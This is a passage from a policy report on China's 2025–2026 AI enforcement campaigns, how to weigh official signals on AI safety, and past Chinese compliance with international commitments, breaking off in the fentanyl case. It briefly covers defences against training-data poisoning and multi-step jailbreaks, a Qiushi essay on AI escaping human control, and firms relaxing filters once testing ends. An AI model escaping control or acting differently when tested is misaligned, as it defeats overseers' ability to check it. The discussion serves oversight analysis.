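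Enforcement continued between the two campaigns. Labels on AI-generated content became compulsory in September 2025. In February 2026 regulators penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabeled content, TechNode (2026) reported. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in April the CAC had local offices issue warnings and correction orders over labels to three popular apps, Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI. All three belong to ByteDance. By early May the authorities had removed more than 98,000 accounts for posting unlabeled AI content, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

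The CAC published results for phase one on 6 July and for phase two on 2 September. The 2025 column uses the totals in Jiang (2025), *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, which cover only the first phase of the 2025 campaign.

| | 2025, phase one (to 20 June) | 2026, phase one (to 6 July) | 2026, phase two (to 2 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products, websites and apps | over 3,500 | over 14,000 | over 2,400 |
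| Items of content removed | over 960,000 | over 6 million | over 5.61 million |
| Accounts | over 3,700 | over 26,000 | over 49,000 |

In phase one of 2026, officials also took down nine open-source datasets and more than 1,300 listings for AI goods. The September figures cannot be running totals since April, because they show fewer items removed than the July figures.

The campaign has no clear formal end. Its four months ran out at the end of August, and the CAC's September report appeared a few days later, with totals "up to now." The nearest thing to a closing statement is the report's last paragraph, where the CAC said that it would sum up the campaign's results, watch for new risks and act promptly against misuse. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) still described the campaign in the present tense on the day the report appeared. By then the authorities had begun a separate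 four-month campaign against AI content harmful to minors, so part of the same work was due to continue until about November. The OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026) recorded that campaign in July.

This leaves few quiet months in 2026. The CAC's enforcement on labels and harmful content may be becoming nearly as intense between campaigns as during them, enough to count as routine.

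### What the totals measure

The totals count actions by officials and platforms, so they can rise because there are more violations, because officials work harder, or because platforms install better filters. Per day of each first phase, officials dealt with about three times as many AI products in 2026 as in 2025, and about five times as many accounts and items of content. The CAC did not estimate how many violations there were in either year, so the totals do not show whether officials caught a larger share. If officials removed 1 million of 10 million illegal posts one year and 6 million of 100 million the next, removals would rise sixfold while the share caught fell from 10 percent to 6 percent.

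The units are also unreliable. TechNode (2025) reported on 12 June that Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 posts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents. Eight days later, the national totals were 960,000 items and 3,500 products. Local offices and the CAC probably count differently, since it is hard to believe that Shanghai did most of the country's work. Zhejiang's platforms reported blocking 25.5 million items and queries, more than 26 times the national total for items, though the queries probably account for much of the difference.

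The CAC wrote that it had "dealt with" (*chuzhi*) 14,000 AI products, which could mean anything from a warning to a shutdown. The German edition of China.org.cn, in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), reported this as 14,000 products removed from the internet.

The totals also do not show what happened afterward. Someone who loses an account can open another, and a company can relax a filter. To measure residual deterrence, a researcher would have to sample new AI videos at regular intervals before, during and after a campaign and count how many carried labels, much as Karplus and Wu used air monitors around power plants.

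The September report also published examples of seven kinds of offense, six of which involved people who post on social media. Some had rewritten *Journey to the West* with lurid new plots, and others had faked disaster footage or made videos of celebrities kissing. The seventh covered AI agents whose pictures or conversations were pornographic or otherwise harmful to minors. Services that refused to correct such problems faced penalties ranging from a warning to closure. Most of those punished in phase two therefore appear to have been users of AI rather than developers.

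### Four provinces and their companies

Provincial cyberspace offices chose their own methods. In phase one, according to the CAC's July report, Beijing combined platform self-checks with regular patrols, automated screening and follow-up of tips. Shanghai set different requirements for different types of platform and had platforms improve their complaint channels. In phase two, Shanghai also published a guide to help the public recognize AI risks.

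The office in Zhejiang, home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, examined the models more closely, checking how well they screened content, whether their training data was safe and how vulnerable they were to poisoning. It then had companies improve how their models judge meaning and retest them frequently. In phase two it gave leading platforms individual compliance advice under the slogan "one company, one policy." Guangdong used technical patrols, manual review, on-site supervision and summonses. It later called a meeting of its main platforms and pressed the operators of individual apps to correct specific problems.

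The CAC described each province's work in a sentence or so, presumably drawn from the province's own account, so the differences may partly reflect what each office chose to report. Zhejiang's approach came closest to inspecting developers, but a province would also give individual advice to companies it wanted to protect, and Zhejiang had made considerable efforts in 2025 to guard DeepSeek.

The July report also credits developers with specific changes:

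- Alibaba improved its matching of content against digital fingerprints, along with its keyword blocking.
- Zhipu built a model that reviews several kinds of media and double-checks conversations in which the user's intention changes over several turns.
- MiniMax detects and blocks attempts to use its AI to write viruses or phishing software.
- DeepSeek added algorithms that look for anomalies when it collects and prepares training data, so that nobody can covertly steer a model with malicious samples.

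The CAC published no tests of whether these changes work. Three of the four are filters on a running service, which a company can loosen later. DeepSeek's change happens before training, so the company has to repeat it for each new model, but the result stays in the model once trained. All four companies also release models that anyone can download, and a filter on a company's own service does not affect copies running elsewhere.

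### How app developers passed inspection

The best account of how technology firms respond to repeated campaigns comes from app privacy. The industry ministry (MIIT), the CAC and two other agencies launched campaigns against apps that misuse personal data in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2023. By June 2022 the ministry had reviewed 3.22 million apps and had at least 3,000 removed from app stores, fewer than one in a thousand. *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from late 2023 with 18 engineers who had worked on getting apps through these reviews. Their employers ranged from 20 staff to 200,000.

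Every month or two, agencies tested a batch of mostly popular apps. They named the offenders in a public bulletin and typically gave each company five business days to fix the problem and submit a new version. If the new version failed, app stores removed the app. The stores also had to review every new app themselves.

Many companies responded by checking their apps before anyone else did. Some paid commercial testers, and others set up security teams to examine each app before release. Two engineers said their companies had invited officials to explain the rules in person. Engineers at rival companies exchanged fixes in chat groups. Six engineers said several departments now shared compliance work.

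They also described ways around the reviews. One engineer said most companies control intrusive features through settings on a remote server, turn them off while an app store reviews the app, and turn them on again after approval. Others had seen companies rewrite their privacy policies to justify collecting data they did not need. App stores reviewed only the version a company submitted, and many updates reached users without review.

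The rules also kept changing. One engineer recalled that Bluetooth information went from not counting as personal data to counting as personal data within a month. App stores sometimes gave contradictory verdicts on the same app. Companies could cut the pay of engineers whose code failed, even when the business model caused the violation.

Some improvements appear to have lasted from one campaign to the next. Six engineers thought there were fewer intrusive apps. One had previously worked on a flashlight app that read users' calendars and signed them up for unauthorized charges. Seven said they now tried to collect only the data an app needed. After the agencies began inspecting the ready-made software components that many apps share, their suppliers started fixing problems without waiting for complaints. Outside studies cited by Jing and colleagues also found that fewer apps were collecting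 device identifiers.

These impressions come from 18 people. Most were recruited from online groups about privacy compliance, so they probably cared more about the subject than other people do. They criticized app stores and their own employers but never the central government, and Jing and colleagues suspect self-censorship. The campaigns also never really stopped, so the interviews cannot show which effects would last if they ended. PPC Land (2026) reported that three agencies announced seven more campaigns on personal information in April 2026. Officials have since reviewed more than 20,000 apps and software components, according to MLex's *China tightens app-data governance, targets ad profiling in nationwide campaign*.

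For AI developers, the remote settings are the most worrying precedent. A chatbot company could run a stricter filter while a provincial office tests its service, then loosen it after approval. The security teams are a more encouraging precedent. They cost money to set up, but a company that expects an inspection every month or two has good reason to keep its team.

### Content enforcement and severe risks

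Little of this concerns the risks that governments discuss with each other, such as an AI system escaping human control, a large cyberattack or help with making a biological weapon. The table shows the overlaps and gaps. It includes official guidance on AI agents from September 2026, which was not part of the campaigns.

| Risk | Where Chinese measures come close | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
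| Cyberattack | MiniMax's blocking of requests for viruses and phishing software | Measuring how good a model is at finding and exploiting security holes |
| Loss of control | Checks on AI agents, mainly for content; official guidance on agents' growing autonomy | Testing whether a model evades its operators, including before release |
| Biological misuse | General filters that might stop some dangerous requests | Testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon |

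The campaigns probably overlap most with work on severe AI risks in the tools they use. Zhipu's check on conversations that change direction could catch a user who approaches a dangerous question in harmless-looking steps. DeepSeek's screening could find training data planted to make a model misbehave, as well as advertising. The drive against unfiled models also helps the CAC learn which services exist, which it would need to know before it could test them. But judging whether a video is vulgar gives little practice in judging whether a model could break out of a test environment.

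Official plans are slowly beginning to address severe risks. The authorities published the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September 2026. It covers the growing autonomy of AI agents, according to Mills, but like its predecessors it is only guidance. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a safety benchmark for AI models that MIIT began building in July. The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will include attempts to trick them into ignoring their safeguards. None of these six categories names loss of control, cyberattacks or biology, though some of the 31 risks under them might.

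Developers publish little that would fill the gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had published safety results that could be matched to the specific model, and only nine had them by the day of release. The companies may have tested more models privately. The filing system requires tests whose results are not made public, but these mostly check the content of answers.

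By early December 2026, no Chinese regulator was publicly known to have penalized a developer for failing to test for severe risks. The known actions against developers concern other matters. Regulators faulted ByteDance's apps over labels, and in May 2025 a national cybersecurity center named 35 apps for illegally collecting personal data, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). The list included the chatbot of Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments.

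The simplest explanation for the lack of penalties is that there is no rule to break, though regulators may have dealt with other cases in private. The Chinese rules that the CAC enforced in its campaigns contain no specific duty to test for severe risks, and the Seoul and domestic commitments are voluntary. By contrast, California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Press reports gave no timetable for the safety standards that the NDRC promised in November, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Until China requires testing for severe risks, the lack of penalties is weak evidence of whether its regulators would enforce such a duty.

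## Reading official signals

Outsiders have no penalties to study when judging whether Beijing will enforce anything on severe AI risks, so they study official statements. A regulatory signal is a statement or action from which officials, firms or foreigners infer what the authorities will enforce. Fines, speeches, editorials and the order in which ministries sign a rule are all signals.

People can take different things from the same signal. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency (the NDRC) promised faster work on an AI law at a briefing on 3 November 2026. Developers would get transition periods and "regulatory sandboxes," in which a firm can try out a product under looser rules, though Wang also expected them to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. For the public, the government would monitor AI's effect on jobs and support workers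 who suffered from it. The briefing also included an appeal to foreign governments to coordinate on vulnerabilities and build trust in each other's AI systems. It offered the least to local officials, who cannot enforce an unfinished law.

The ifeng article presented all this as one of the world's most comprehensive frameworks for AI safety. A provincial official who wanted to protect a developer could just as easily and accurately quote Wang's passage on sandboxes.

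### Authority and cost

Two scales help in judging a signal. One is authority, which depends on who is speaking and in what form. State-media commentaries and briefings by mid-ranking officials rank near the bottom. A formal ministry notice ranks higher, and a rule signed by several ministries higher still. At the top are State Council plans and meetings of the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders. Orders from that level go to local Party committees, which can make every department under them act, whereas a single ministry usually has to rely on its own local offices.

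The other scale is cost. A costly signal is one that would require a sacrifice from a government with no intention of following through. Speeches require almost none. Assigning staff takes them away from other work, and a budget takes money from other projects. Legislation uses up scarce time in the legislature and is awkward to undo. The costliest signal is usually a penalty on a company that the government wants to succeed.

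Signals that are burdensome to send are more informative because a government that doesn't mean them is much less likely to send them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing is serious about testing models for severe risks. If a serious government would give a speech on the subject with a probability of 0.9 and an unserious one with a probability of 0.8, a speech should raise the estimate only to 33 percent. Now suppose a serious government would pass a law requiring such tests within two years with a probability of 0.5, and an unserious one with a probability of 0.1. If the law passes, the estimate should rise from 30 to 68 percent. If two years go by without it, the estimate should fall to 19 percent.

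A leader's speech has great authority but requires little sacrifice, while a city office that fines the city's largest employer has little authority but may sacrifice a lot by doing so.

### Vague orders and clear ones

Even an order from China's top leaders may not specify what to do. In *Decoding Xi Jinping*, the political economist Yuen Yuen Ang (2021) noted that Party leaders have often announced their programs in vague slogans, from Deng Xiaoping's "socialism with Chinese characteristics" to Xi's "China Dream." Ang thinks leaders choose when to be vague and when to be clear. She therefore considers it only partly true that Beijing governs by being vague and leaving the details to others, as many scholars have concluded.

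Ang sorts central directives into three main colors. Grey directives neither approve nor forbid something, or openly invite officials to experiment. In 1979, for example, the State Council urged local governments to explore collective enterprises "according to local conditions." Black directives clearly approve, as when the State Council endorsed these enterprises in 1984 after they did well. Their number then jumped. Red directives forbid, as when the State Council capped the country's water use in 2011 at 670 billion cubic meters a year and divided the total into quotas that counted in officials' evaluations.

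Ang classified 4,923 directives that the State Council and the Party's Central Office issued between 1978 and 2017, using software to count 184 telltale words, such as "explore" for grey and "must not" for red. About 43 percent of the directives were administrative notices with no real policy content, 23 percent were grey, 20 percent black and 14 percent red. Excluding the administrative notices, about 60 percent were clear, meaning black or red.

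The mix varied by subject. In public security, 28 percent of directives were red. In new industries, which include e-commerce, ride-hailing and AI, 59 percent were grey, and in Xi's first five years 71 percent were grey and none red. Ang argues that this is because leaders allow flexibility where they are uncertain and draw red lines where stability is at stake. Later AI policy fits this pattern fairly well. The rules on what a chatbot may say are precise enough to include a pass mark, while official guidance on loss of control sets no duties.

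Word counts only measure how an order reads, though, and officials may ignore a clear order. For example, influential factories broke clear emission limits before the central inspections. The data also end in 2017, three years before the technology crackdown.

The "AI+" program, which promotes AI across the economy, is an example of a vague signal that prompts action. The State Council set it out in August 2025 in "opinions" (*yijian*). In Ang's count, 37 percent of such documents were grey and only 8 percent red. The program aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, but the target is national, and no particular mayor is accountable for meeting it.

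Mayors respond even to a vague AI program, because almost any project with some AI in it can count as support. A new data center or a hospital chatbot may impress superiors, while doing nothing may look like a lack of enthusiasm. Beijing can still decide later that some places went too far. A vague call for safety is probably less effective, because it brings a city no investment and an official who ignores it is unlikely to get into trouble until something goes wrong.

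### The carbon correction of July 2021

The Politburo used this freedom in 2021. China had pledged at the United Nations in September 2020 to become carbon neutral. Dialogue Earth reported that local governments, state companies and private firms took up the goal so eagerly that analysts worried about rising commodity prices. On 30 July 2021 the Politburo called for officials to "rectify campaign-style carbon reduction," as translated in Carbon Brief's *China issues new ‘single-game’ instructions to guide its climate action*. Reuters reported that the planning agency had used similar words nine days earlier.

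The Politburo was complaining about local officials who had overshot while pursuing a distant national goal. Their actions were closer to van der Kamp's blunt force than to campaign-style enforcement in the usual sense, because Beijing had not ordered a short drive with a command group and a closing date.

But Caixin's *Chinese Leaders Call to Curb Over-Aggressive Moves to Cut Emissions* (2021) reported that leaders at the same meeting also asked for a national plan on peak emissions "as soon as possible" and told officials to stop the "blind development" of projects with high emissions and energy use. A mayor could take the meeting's orders as permission to reopen a steel mill but not to build another. Reuters reported that some foreign observers feared China was backing away from its climate commitments.

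Analysts argued over the phrase until August, when the planning agency formally explained it, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 19 August 2021* (2021). Its spokesperson, Meng Wei, criticized indiscriminate shutdowns of energy-intensive projects, sudden cuts in loans to coal-fired power projects, and the hope that some technology would solve the problem once and for all. Xinhua Silk Road quoted Meng as saying that these practices went against the "original intention" of the climate goals.

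The July statement had the highest possible authority, but outsiders could not tell what it meant until a lower-ranking official supplied the detail nearly three weeks later. The leaders gave up little by issuing the statement, and many local governments were already willing to reopen their factories. The plan on peak emissions, which the State Council published that October, was better evidence that the goal was still in place than anything in the July text.

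### Three signals in November 2026

Three signals on AI safety came within about two weeks of each other in November 2026, and each is easy to overrate.

Wang Ruomeng, whom Caixin identified as a deputy department head at the planning agency, gave no date for the law. The state was quicker to spend money on growth. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had already invested in its first projects by October, according to a headline on the same Caixin page.

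The second, more dramatic signal was an essay on global AI governance published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal. The essay claimed that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*) AI could develop goals humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

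The signature, "Qing Yuan," is probably a pen name. Tsai Wen-hsuan of Academia Sinica in Taiwan explains that Party bodies often publish through writing groups whose pen names hint at who they are. "Zhong Zuwen," for example, is the pen name of the writing group of the Central Organization Department, which manages Party personnel. Chinese officials can often tell from the signature whose view they are reading, but foreigners who cannot decode "Qing Yuan" can judge the piece only by the journal's standing.

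Most of the essay is about other matters, including the gap between rich and poor countries and American-style export controls. The author wants red lines and human control, but also wants industry to have room to experiment and each country to have the right to choose its own regulation. The essay recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Governments that followed this advice would address loss of control late.

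Still, the essay probably reflects more than one writer's opinion. Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks before it appeared, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In May, AI Safety in China reported, a leading Beijing think tank had warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear and biological dangers. The idea had therefore moved up the authority scale in six months. The shift was not steady, since Beijing had dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" as late as 1 October, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on human survival word for word, so its editors evidently still stood by it.

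The third signal came on 19 November, when Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to be kept under human control. His authority could hardly be greater, but a remark to a foreign president is not a directive, and no provincial office had to act on it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that Xi had made a similar case for cooperation in Shanghai in July. His call for human control closely matches a line in the *Qiushi* essay, but the Xinhua account does not mention human survival.

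The table places these signals on the two scales, with the 2021 fine on Alibaba for comparison.

| Signal | Authority | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo on carbon reduction, July 2021 | Highest: a formal meeting of the top leaders | Low: words alone |
| Fine on Alibaba, April 2021 | Middle: a national regulator | High: a record penalty on a leading company |
| Planning agency on an AI law, 3 November 2026 | Low: a deputy department head at a press briefing | Low: a promise with no date |
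| *Qiushi* essay, 16 November 2026 | Middle: the Party's theoretical journal, probably under a pen name | Low: an article that sets no duties |
| Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | High: the top leader, but not a directive | Low: repeats an earlier position |

The three November signals are also weaker evidence than three independent signals would be, because all came around a summit that China was hosting, and the *Qiushi* author cited Xi's July speech as the basic guide. They make it more likely that the leadership takes loss of control seriously, but they provide little evidence about whether inspectors will ever check for it.

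A duller announcement on 24 November probably took more work. An official of the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees standards, said that China had drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI with several other countries, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The risks mentioned were deepfakes and model poisoning, much the same ones that the CAC's campaigns already cover, so the work put into the guideline is poor evidence of commitment on other kinds of risk.

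### What a costly signal on AI safety would look like

A draft AI law would be a good sign if it required developers to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, specified which agency would check the results, and went to the legislature with a date. A law that only encouraged such tests would be a much smaller commitment, so outsiders could infer less from it. A permanent office of evaluators would be another good sign, particularly if its staff were not on loan from other agencies.

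The strongest signal would be a decision to delay a new model from DeepSeek or Alibaba because it had failed a safety test, while Beijing was urging the whole economy to adopt AI. A fine would mean less, because even the maximum under the amended Cybersecurity Law would be tiny for Alibaba. An official public account of a serious incident at a Chinese developer would also be a strong signal. It would embarrass the company and its province and help foreign competitors, so a government that only wanted to look responsible would be unlikely to publish one.

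### Is a crackdown a credible signal?

By this reasoning, a crackdown should be very convincing. Beijing accepted enormous losses in the market value of China's leading companies, and any company watching in 2020 and 2021 could see that the leadership was able to hurt it.

But companies also needed to know what the leadership would do the following year, and the crackdown was a poor guide to that. The severity of the summer of 2021 lasted only about six more months. Even the fines could mislead. Didi was fined in July 2022, after the easing had begun, but the fine ended a case that the CAC had opened a year earlier, so it was better evidence of policy in 2021 than in 2022.

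The economic damage from a crackdown can also shorten it, because leaders have more reason to stop as the losses of investment and jobs mount. Linyi, for example, had to reverse its factory closures within months.

A crackdown is better evidence of future enforcement when its results are hard to reverse. The tutoring ban met this test by destroying most of an industry. The central environmental inspections met it to a lesser degree, through Beijing's public commitment to another round.

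## How earlier Chinese commitments to other states were enforced

China's promises on AI are too recent to show how it behaves once a promise becomes hard to keep, but some of its older promises to other governments have reached that point. The four cases below concern pirated goods, a banned gas, commercial hacking and fentanyl. For each one, it helps to know what China promised, who could check, how Chinese agencies enforced the promise, and what happened when relations with the other side changed.

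### Pirated discs and software

In January 1992, under threat of American tariffs, China promised the United States that it would bring its patent and copyright laws up to international standards. It rewrote the laws fairly quickly, but factories in the south kept pressing millions of pirated compact discs.

The next agreement, in February 1995, therefore dealt with enforcement. The two governments reached it just before tariffs on about $1 billion of Chinese goods were due to take effect. China agreed to a six-month "special enforcement period" with task forces and intensive raids, so American negotiators had in effect written a campaign into the agreement.

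China carried out the raids, but disc piracy continued. In 1996 the United States threatened tariffs on roughly $2 billion of Chinese goods, and it dropped the threat that June after China closed 15 disc factories.

Foreign companies did most of the checking, by paying investigators and estimating how much of the market was pirated. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, estimated that 96 percent of the business software used in China in 1996 was unlicensed, and more than 90 percent in 2001. The group had an interest in a high number, but no neutral body was measuring piracy.

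In *The Politics of Piracy* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Mertha argues that American pressure worked well in changing the text of national laws but much less well in changing the behavior of local officials. Trademarks were a partial exception because of an arrangement that Washington had not negotiated. Foreign firms brought evidence directly to local offices, and two rival agencies competed to handle the cases, which gave officials a reason to carry out raids.

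Martin Dimitrov's *Piracy and the State* (2009) reports that China carried out more enforcement per head against piracy and counterfeiting than any other country in the study, yet still had the highest levels of both. Dimitrov argues that copyright and trademark enforcement was plentiful but poor because it came in unpredictable and often arbitrary campaigns. Patents received far less enforcement, but it was more consistent, transparent and fair. Dimitrov found that good enforcement was emerging mainly where foreign and domestic pressure was weakest.

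If that is right, foreign pressure tends to produce campaigns, because officials who must show results by a deadline will stage raids. But patents also differ from pop music in other ways that could explain much of their better enforcement, even if pressure had no effect. A patent dispute is usually between two identifiable companies, often in court, and many Chinese companies own patents they want to protect.

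After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, the United States could no longer easily threaten tariffs on its own, so in 2007 it took its complaint about intellectual property enforcement to the organization. In 2009 a panel upheld some American claims about copyright law and customs. It did not uphold the main claim, that China set its thresholds for criminal prosecution too high, because the United States had not supplied enough evidence about the Chinese market. In the 2020 trade deal between the two countries, China again promised to increase the number of its enforcement actions, 25 years after the first special enforcement period.

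### CFC-11

CFC-11, a gas once used in refrigeration and to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the layer, agreed to end CFC-11 production worldwide by 2010. China joined the treaty in 1991. Richer members paid into a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, and China received the largest share.

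Outsiders can check this promise without entering China, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and breaks down slowly. A molecule lasts about 57 years on average, so with no new emissions the concentration would fall by about 1.7 percent a year. A slower fall means that emissions are continuing, though some are normal because old foam and refrigerators leak.

From 2002 to 2012 the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 0.85 percent a year. It should then have fallen faster as the old stock ran down, but by 2015–2017 the fall had slowed to 0.4 percent a year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000, although countries were reporting almost no production. Changes in atmospheric circulation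 might have accounted for up to half of the apparent increase. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 had also begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases in air from eastern Asia.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the global increase to eastern China. They used measurements from island stations in South Korea and Japan, which often receive air from the Chinese mainland, and traced polluted air back to its origin. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, because too few stations cover the other regions.

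Two papers published together in 2021 described the fall. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes in one year. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) found that eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. The table gives the final estimates from *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), issued by NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks.

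| Thousand tonnes of CFC-11 a year | 2008–2012 | Elevated years, from 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 15 ± 4 | 5 ± 1 |

*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) gives the fullest account of what China did in between. After the first paper appeared in May 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, bought chemicals online in China and tested them. It found foam makers using CFC-11 in a ready-mixed ingredient known as "white agent." Some firms had secretly gone back to CFC-11 because a substitute had become expensive just as new building codes raised demand for insulation.

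The group handed out its report at a treaty meeting that July, and China's delegate denounced it as "baseless accusations." But within weeks, the environment ministry called the enforcement heads of 31 provinces to Beijing to plan a special campaign, according to R744's *China to launch special ODS law enforcement campaign*. In November, China told the other members that its monitoring system for such gases was "extremely weak."

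The first campaign, from August to October 2018, covered 1,172 companies. Inspectors found CFC-11 in the products of ten of them, and the authorities fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan. A second campaign in the summer of 2019 covered 656 companies in 11 provinces, and samples from 37 of them were suspicious. *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), China's own account to the treaty members, which the UN Environment Programme circulated, also describes three hidden factories that the authorities destroyed, including one behind a seafood workshop in the northeastern city of Dandong.

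Inspectors found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the three factories, under 1 percent of one year's excess emissions from eastern China. The authorities had seized 84 tonnes from 2010 to mid-2018, according to ministry figures in China Daily. In May 2019, the same week that Rigby and colleagues published, a ministry center said that the campaign had found no large-scale use and that significant consumption was "impossible," according to *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019).

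Emissions fell anyway. Deterrence is the simplest explanation, since producers who heard about the raids had good reason to stop before inspectors found them. But some of the fall in production may have come before the scandal and the campaign. Park and colleagues tracked two other gases associated with making CFC-11, and these declined one to two years before CFC-11 did, which puts the fall in production in 2017–2018. The central environmental inspections had reached every province by late 2017 and may have closed some of the illegal plants without targeting CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues still thought that stricter enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, was probably responsible.

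The lasting changes came further up the supply chain. CFC-11 is made from carbon tetrachloride, which only 16 plants in China produced, as a by-product. From June 2019 the ministry kept supervisors at all 16 continuously, in two-week shifts, and ordered the plants to install meters that report output online. This started too late to explain much of the fall in 2019, but it makes a return to illegal production harder. The ministry also built testing laboratories and gave provincial inspectors portable detectors. Revised regulations with higher penalties, promised for 2020, took until January 2024, and Yang considers emissions monitoring an unsolved problem.

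This happened while the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other, and an American government agency had supplied much of the evidence. China kept reporting to the treaty bodies, and it invited the Environmental Investigation Agency to discuss enforcement and monitoring in 2018 and to attend an official ozone event in Shandong in 2019. Financial pressure may have helped. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* noted that involving the Multilateral Fund opened the way to financial penalties, and Japan said it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund if illegal production continued. The fund's committee also had China report back on enforcement at two later meetings, according to UNEP.

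### Commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. Obama called this a "common understanding," according to the transcript held by The American Presidency Project. It did not cover spying for national security. A high-level dialogue would meet twice a year to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

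In this case the Chinese state had made the promise and was also the main suspect. China ran no public campaign, although its police reportedly arrested a few hackers at American request shortly before Xi's visit. Real enforcement would have required discipline within the armed forces and the intelligence services, which outsiders could observe only through its effects.

The best public measurement came from the American security firm FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it linked to China. According to the legal website Lawfare, their active intrusions fell from 60 or 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than 10 a month from autumn 2015. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) put the fall at 90 percent in two years and reported that China appeared to security executives to be keeping its word.

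However, Chinese cyberattacks began to decline in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016). FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) discusses influences besides the agreement. Xi was reorganizing the military and bringing its hackers under central control, private firms had exposed Chinese groups in 2013, and the United States had indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army in May 2014. Some Obama officials took the decline as proof that their approach had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

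The promise cannot have started the decline, but it may have helped complete it, because the count reached its lowest level at about the time of the summit. The reorganization and the threat of sanctions would be expected to produce much the same curve. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, so the count would fall if hackers became more careful, even if they were just as active. The firm described the threat as less voluminous but more focused, and it had found new break-ins at American semiconductor, software and aerospace companies since late 2015. The security firm CrowdStrike had reported attempts against American companies starting the day after the announcement.

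American officials later concluded that China had broken its 2015 commitment. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. That December the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to break into firms that manage other companies' computer systems. The deputy attorney general said this violated the commitment. China denied the accusation.

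By 2018 the trade war was under way, and China may have stopped restraining its hackers because it no longer had good relations to protect. Alternatively, the military's hackers may really have cut back while the state security ministry took over their work, in which case the promise had never changed much. The accusations were also more useful to Washington then than they would have been in 2016. Private counts and secret intelligence are not enough to decide between these possibilities, and no neutral body was in a position to do so.

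### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that can kill in doses of a few milligrams. In the 2010s much of the illegal supply in the United States came by post from Chinese sellers. Whenever China banned one version, chemists altered the molecule slightly and sold the new one legally. At the end of 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control the whole class of related drugs, and it did so from 1 May 2019.

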